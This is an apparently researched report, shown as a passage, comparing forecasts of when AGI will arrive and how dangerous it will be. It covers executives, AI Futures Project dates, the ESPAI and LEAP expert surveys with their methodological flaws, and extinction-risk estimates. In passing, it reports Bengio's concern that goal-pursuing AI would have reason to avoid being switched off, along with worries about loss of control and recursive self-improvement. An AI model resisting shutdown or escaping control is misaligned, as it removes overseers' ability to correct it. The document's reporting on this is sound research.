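Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. By September 2026, he was calling the speed of progress a "warning sign" and a reason to slow down, in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*.

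OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. Altman had been more specific in October 2025, when he set OpenAI the goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. He said his confidence that companies could start that process with nothing going wrong was "not super-high", and he wanted governments to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that three months before the podcast, he argued that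 safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-documented forecasts by named individuals come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their old estimates. Each date below is a median, meaning the forecaster thought there was an even chance that AGI would exist by then.

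| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the 37 months from December 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's predicted date moved about 41 months later. That is a slippage of 1.1 months per month, about as bad as Musk's worst. Unlike Musk, Kokotajlo published his uncertainty along with his dates and usually gave a reason when he changed them.

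Several newspapers later reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for the end of humanity, making the shift look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. *AI 2027* was set in the year its lead author thought most likely, which can come well before the median. (A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028.) Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and his co-authors' medians ranged into the early 2030s. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

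Until August 2026 the group mainly extrapolated task lengths. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January the best measured model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take an engineer five hours, and that this length had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Forecasters choose a task length that would amount to automating the job, then count the doublings needed to reach it. Going from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours requires between eight and nine doublings, which would take four years at 5.5 months per doubling and just under three years at four months.

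Small changes in the assumptions therefore move the date a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the task length required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His median for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest uncertainty is whether each doubling comes more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this one parameter could move the group's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody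 knows what task length, if any, corresponds to full automation. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they also tried extrapolating revenue.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, published less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without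 it, will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for that milestone was 2035.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a similar lesson from the same investigation. If faster research produces better AI, and that AI speeds up research further, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

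The November forecast is less secure than the agreement among its authors suggests. They checked it with several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of those methods depend on recent data from one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The authors also wrote in a hurry and acknowledged that their modeling might contain errors. Still, they have moved their dates both earlier and later as evidence came in.

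### Scientists who warn of danger

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Musk has given the same odds but no deadline. Hinton thought that AI smarter than people would probably arrive within twenty years. He worries mainly because less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only example he could think of was a baby's control over its mother, which took a great deal of evolution to produce.

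Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, estimated in 2023 that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. He is most concerned about systems that pursue their own goals, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

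Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gives a higher figure. He personally puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). That averages at least 1% a year, but Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so he must expect most of the danger to come from later ones.

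### Those who doubt the dates or the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He thinks language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and any understanding of the physical world, and that making them larger won't fix this. He thought human-level AI might be about ten years away and would need "world models", which learn to predict what happens in an environment. He also expects engineers will be able to design such systems to stay within the objectives people give them.

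Marcus, whose criticism of Musk came up earlier, also bases his case on abilities that AI lacks, above all reliable reasoning and a grasp of fact. Recent progress has weakened his case on mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict in July 2025 how far AI would get in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in the field. But Marcus had conceded nothing on reliability as of September.

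In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if research advances a good deal. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it and getting people to adopt those products, and they argue that different limits slow each step. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electricity because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous to be among the slowest to adopt AI. Passing the bar exam does not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, because most of that job is work the exam does not test.

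They apply the same reasoning to danger, which they think depends on a system's power to change the world. They argue that a system gets that power only if people give it access and authority, so companies and regulators can limit the damage with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. When Narayanan debated Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025, he maintained that AI was powerful but controllable and would reshape society slowly.

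The economy has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. But their argument is weakest against the scenario that worries Kokotajlo, in which the important adoption takes place inside an AI company. Anthropic's researchers can use its models without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future. They disagree mainly about how likely that is.

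Ege Erdil has moved further than the other doubters. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he founded the automation company Mechanize, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would take another three decades. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, but Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the two agreed on a lot. Both thought the probabilities were close enough that society needs a plan either way.

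Erdil's case also shows why progress on benchmarks doesn't settle disagreements about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still predict different dates, because one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. This is a major difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

### Timing and danger are separate questions

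The grid below divides people by whether they expect AI to match humans across cognitive work by the end of 2030 and whether they treat extinction or permanent loss of control as a serious possibility. Hassabis and Legg have given no recent probability of catastrophe, but they are in the top row because they, like Altman and Amodei, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

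| | Probably by the end of 2030 | Probably later, or a range extending well past 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Musk, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg (for minimal AGI), Kokotajlo, Lifland (November 2026) | Hinton, Bengio, Lifland (January 2026) |
| **Manageable** | Ray Kurzweil | LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor |

Kurzweil, the futurist whose forecast for 2029 prompted Musk's reply in 2024, expects people to merge with machines and benefit enormously. He agrees with Musk about the timing but shares little of his fear. Lifland changed his timeline within a year but not his view of the danger, because the evidence that moved him was about the speed of research.

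Not everyone fits. Hubinger's risk estimate doesn't include a date for AGI. Marcus thinks AGI is far off but wants strict regulation. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that unreliable systems can do great harm in the wrong hands. Erdil belongs in the right-hand column, but his row is less clear. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

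The two questions are connected in practice because earlier dates leave less time for safety research. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause partly because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe by 2027. Someone who expected the same system in 2045 could think it equally dangerous but see no reason to pause now.

### Do executives exaggerate?

Other executives, like Musk, are suspected of giving dates that help attract investors. Their companies also compete for a small number of researchers, who are more likely to join one that seems close to AGI. 80,000 Hours adds that executives can be biased without being dishonest, because the people who end up running AGI companies are those who believe in AGI.

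People who have left the companies say much the same. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose stock worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticize the company. These choices are good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that their dates are right, because former employees were selected in the same way as current ones and spent years among colleagues who shared their expectations.

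Insiders have also moved their dates later, which someone who only wanted to attract money would avoid. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published at least two precise dates under roughly similar definitions. Amodei's date moved later during 2025, as did those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved earlier. Amodei's 2025 revision, at least, went in the same direction as those of people with nothing to sell. His dates may still all be too early by the same amount, because the direction of a revision doesn't show whether the date itself is right.

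Mechanize is a different kind of counterexample. Its founders want to automate all work and would gain from telling investors that this will happen soon, yet they predict that AGI is three decades away. The doubters have financial interests too. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, so he now profits if investors believe that language models are a dead end.

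Past accuracy is a better guide than motive. According to Todd, company leaders were among the few who were too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion gives a range of 2028 to 2035, although a correction based on short-term promises may not apply to AGI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting four misses among five settled forecasts, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and it counts a forecast that came true a few months late as a miss.

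In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent safety organization, wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected this prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. He thought that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. METR's central estimate for November 2026 was a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress, mostly due to AI. That is considerably harder to achieve than a doubling of engineering speed, so Greenblatt could be right about Anthropic's deadline even if his own forecast for the same period was too slow.

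## When do surveyed experts expect AI to match or surpass humans?

In the main surveys, experts expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, about twenty years later than Musk and most company leaders do. Researchers surveyed by ESPAI in October 2023 gave a date of 2047, and those surveyed by LEAP in spring 2026 gave 2050. Because the surveys were taken at different times and used different questions, the similar dates don't necessarily show agreement.

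### The polls before ESPAI

Polls on this subject go back half a century, and Müller and Bostrom describe several of them alongside their own survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. The most common answer was more than 50 years, or after 2022. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Yet 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI typically gave an even chance that AI would be doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Three years of progress can't explain that difference, but the choice of respondents may, since people who go to a conference on AGI usually think it is worth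 working on.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the one the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) later used. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

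The choice of groups affected the result. The AGI group, the largest of the four, had a median of 2040, the same as the overall figure. The most cited authors and the Greek researchers both gave 2050, and the philosophy group 2048. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their averages. When asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 respondents ticked "never". Counting those answers as a very late year would probably have made the 2075 figure later.

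### Three rounds of ESPAI

ESPAI surveys published authors instead of conference audiences. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the 2023 round had 2,778 from five conferences and a journal. Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labor.

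| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023. ChatGPT came out during those 14 months. Grace and colleagues also added respondents from more venues, but their opinions were similar to those of respondents from the original two, so most of the shift was probably a real change in opinion.

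ESPAI respondents expected HLMI in 45 years when surveyed in 2016, in about 37 years in 2022 and in 24 years in 2023. These forecasts don't fit the common joke that human-level AI is always about 25 years away, though Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions tend to cluster around that figure.

Respondents don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on their forecasts for particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The dates had little room to move earlier, since respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. It is harder to explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer rounds, even though HLMI, which includes all of them, had an earlier one.

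The averages also don't show how unsure respondents were. In 2023 their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In all three rounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. The arrival date doesn't depend on where forecasters went to college, so at least one of these groups must be systematically wrong.

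### Why the same survey gives 2047 and 2116

In every round, respondents put high-level machine intelligence and full automation more than sixty years apart, although the two dates should nearly coincide. Because the gap recurs, it is unlikely to come from one unusual sample.

The earlier questions may be one cause of the gap. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for automating every job. No such questions came before the HLMI question. Unlike the full-automation question, it included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but it's hard to believe that allowing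 for disruptions such as wars and funding cuts added 69 years.

If the preparation explains the gap, either date could be misleading. People who answered the HLMI question may have forgotten about the hardest tasks, in which case 2047 is earlier than they would say after more thought. Or the other group may have dwelt too much on one occupation that is hard to automate. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This slightly favors the earlier date, although each answer covered only one area of AI, and the last few tasks in a field may be harder than the first.

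A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Both formats measure the same belief, but the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's implied an even chance by 2057, 34 years away. The published 2047 estimate combines the two.

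Most researchers probably work out a date only when asked, so their answer depends on what the question brings to mind. A ten-year difference between a forecaster's estimate and ESPAI's is small, since changing the format of the question alone shifts the result by 17 years.

Changes between survey rounds are more informative because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. Even the 2023 question format that gave the later HLMI date put it 34 years away, a shorter wait than the combined figure from 2022. Sarma and colleagues likewise trust the movement of AGI forecasts toward earlier dates, which appears across several methods, more than any particular year.

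AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post asking for newer surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In January 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was an October 2025 explanation of the survey's methods. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

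The 2047 date therefore comes from people who had used ChatGPT but had seen nothing released after October 2023. A new round of the survey would probably give an earlier date. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus users are a different group and define the milestone differently, but they were reacting to the same systems.

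### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to avoid several of these problems. LEAP surveys the same people about once a month, so it can track how individuals change their minds. It has detailed rules for settling each question, and it pays each expert up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. ESPAI's payment did not depend on accuracy.

The 339 experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists and about four-fifths of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Twelve of the 339 have appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

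Few people agree to that much work. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's main recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys, about half of ESPAI's response rate. The remaining panelists joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited.

Respondents also differed from the full group of invitees. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees, while employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Either imbalance could have shifted the forecasts, but reweighting the responses to bring both shares close to those among invitees barely changed the main results.

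Differences between the four professions' forecasts were also small and rarely statistically significant. Economists were not consistently more skeptical, nor were people in the industry more bullish. But individual experts disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

### The 23% that was not a probability

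In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) later used similar scenarios and describes them as follows. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The rapid scenario is the closest of the three to what company leaders predict.

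Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. When Murphy and colleagues released the results in November 2025, they reported these figures as the chances of each scenario happening, which they had not asked the experts to estimate.

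The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the LEAP paper had mixed up three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The experts were supposed to forecast the share, which is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that she will win. But a footnote described the experts' answers as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress itself.

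Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so the average share she should expect is 26% (20% of 90% plus 80% of 10%). LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving their average expectation, so her best answer is 26% even though she thinks the chance is 20%. If LEAP scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

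With the same assumptions about how the panel would vote, a predicted share of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 16%. Other assumptions would give other figures, and probably few experts did this calculation. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading the question.

Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, had noticed the problem first. After discussing it with titotal, the LEAP team corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. LEAP asked experts to predict the panel's votes so that it could score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, argued that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings,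 since each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood. The correction fixed how the paper describes the answers, but some respondents probably gave a share of panelists and others a probability, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, which the correction doesn't address. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but putting such an ambitious scenario at the bottom of the scale may have led some to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

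The study by Karger and colleagues is a better guide to the probability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents divided 100% among the three scenarios. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These results are an imperfect check on the 23% figure, because the samples were different and the question was still about which scenario a panel of experts would choose. Even so, a single estimate of how likely experts think rapid progress is by 2030 should be closer to 15% than to 23%.

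### LEAP's date for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked directly about AGI, which it defines in terms of non-physical work only. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

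The years 2039 and 2065 show how uncertain a typical expert is, not how far the experts disagree with one another.

Unlike the scenario question, this one called for a probability, but it was the probability that a majority of the panel would agree that a system qualifies as AGI. The panel could reach that majority years after AGI arrives if panelists are slow to accept that a system qualifies, or before it arrives if they are too easily impressed.

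LEAP's 2050 is surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's 2047. LEAP's AGI should come before HLMI because it excludes physical work, which HLMI includes. LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of progress, and they named years for given probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI. The need for a majority of the panel to agree may account for some of the difference. LEAP also takes the median of its experts' answers, while ESPAI averages whole curves. LEAP's experts spend longer on each question and have a financial reason to be accurate. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most, but the comparison is another reason not to read much into a gap of a few years between surveys.

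The institute had not asked this AGI question in earlier waves, so nobody can say how far LEAP's date has moved. Another question provides indirect evidence that views are shifting. In both the first wave and this one, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the average expert's expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had expected slightly less AI progress than experts in the first three waves, but by spring 2026 they expected AGI three years sooner than experts did.

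Most panelists changed their ratings only a little. Among panelists and members of the public who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their first rating, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The same wave shows where the experts disagree with forecasters who expect AGI soon. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. If task lengths kept doubling every 5.5 months after the experts' 2030 date, a rate the AI Futures Project once used, AI would complete software projects that take a person a year by about 2034. Yet the experts' median date for AGI is sixteen years later. Either they expect the doublings to slow down, or they think software is much easier for AI than other office work.

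These answers are more than six months old. The next wave, in May and June, covered catastrophic risks and did not update the AGI date. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. LEAP's experts did not have that evidence when they answered.

### How far apart are Musk and the experts?

Musk's forecasts are unconditional, so a fair comparison multiplies each of LEAP's conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

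| By | Chance of AGI if it arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which implies a date of about 2057. A headline saying experts expect AGI "by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early if it means they think AGI is more likely than not by then.

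In December 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, so the figure for 2030 must be lower. A straight line between ESPAI's estimates for HLMI, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, gives about 16% by 2030. Musk's July 2026 guess of roughly five years was more tentative, but it still put the date for an even chance around 2031 at the latest, more than 25 years before the experts' 2057.

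The multiplication is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and their chances of its arriving by 2050, if it arrives at all, are 20%, 50% and 80%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, so their product is always 40%, but the median of the three overall chances depends on who gave which answer.

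| Chance by 2050, if AGI arrives, from the experts who gave 50%, 80% and 95% | Their overall chances by 2050 | True median |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 10%, 40%, 76% | 40% |
| 20%, 80%, 50% | 10%, 64%, 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 50%, 20%, 80% | 25%, 16%, 76% | 25% |

In the first row, the experts most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, and the shortcut gives the exact answer. This pattern seems the most natural, so 40% is probably close. Even the highest of the three medians is far below Musk's figure, and it is for a date twenty years later.

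The disagreement is larger than the difference between these numbers, because Musk's far higher probability is for the all-humans threshold, which is much harder to reach than LEAP's AGI. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and it requires a system to beat a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, but not the best person in the field or everyone in the field working together.

LEAP's definition is stricter in some practical ways. The system has to be for sale at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel has to recognize it as AGI. A system that existed only inside a company and was very expensive to run could still meet Musk's threshold. LEAP's extra requirements might delay its date by a few years, but they could hardly delay it by 25.

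Neither survey has asked about the all-humans threshold. The closest questions concern how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 10% and 75% on a slightly different question. Combining ESPAI's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 with the 60% chance of vastly better AI within the next thirty years gives at least a 30% chance by 2077. The total would be somewhat higher because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and lead to vastly better AI in less than thirty years.

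Musk's argument implies a much shorter gap between AI matching one person and AI surpassing all of humanity. If counting copies of an AI is a fair measure, the gap could be about four years or less. Combining that measure with LEAP's conditional median for AGI would mean AI surpasses humanity in the mid-2050s.

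## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

In most expert surveys, the typical respondent puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or less. People who work on AI safety give figures several times higher. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists estimates from effectively zero, by LeCun, to 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Much of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people have different outcomes and deadlines in mind.

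### AI researchers in 2023

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. In a separate question, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
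|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Grace and colleagues report that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, depending on which of four wordings the question used. The low figure comes from the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The high figure must come from the question about control, because only that question had a median as high as 10%.

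The control question produced the highest answers, with a median twice that of the question about AI-caused extinction in general. Yet losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. The same thing happened in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific way for a disaster to happen probably makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to think that things they can easily imagine are more likely.

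Adding a 100-year time limit to the question lowered the mean estimate by only slightly more than a tenth. Either researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

The answers to the first and third questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The mean answer to the HLMI question fell from 14% to 9%. If researchers thought an earlier arrival would leave too little time to make AI safe, their estimates should have risen.

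About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In another part of the survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a researcher can think the public worries for the wrong reasons and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

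AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that 97% of respondents answered one of the two types of extinction question and 95% answered the other, although some critics suspected that only a handful had. A more serious problem is that 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. Another is the expertise of those who did, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many highly skilled AI experts knew little about the core concepts of AI safety. Someone who has never studied the arguments might underestimate the risk, or might pick 5% because it sounds cautious.

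### The forecasting tournament of 2022

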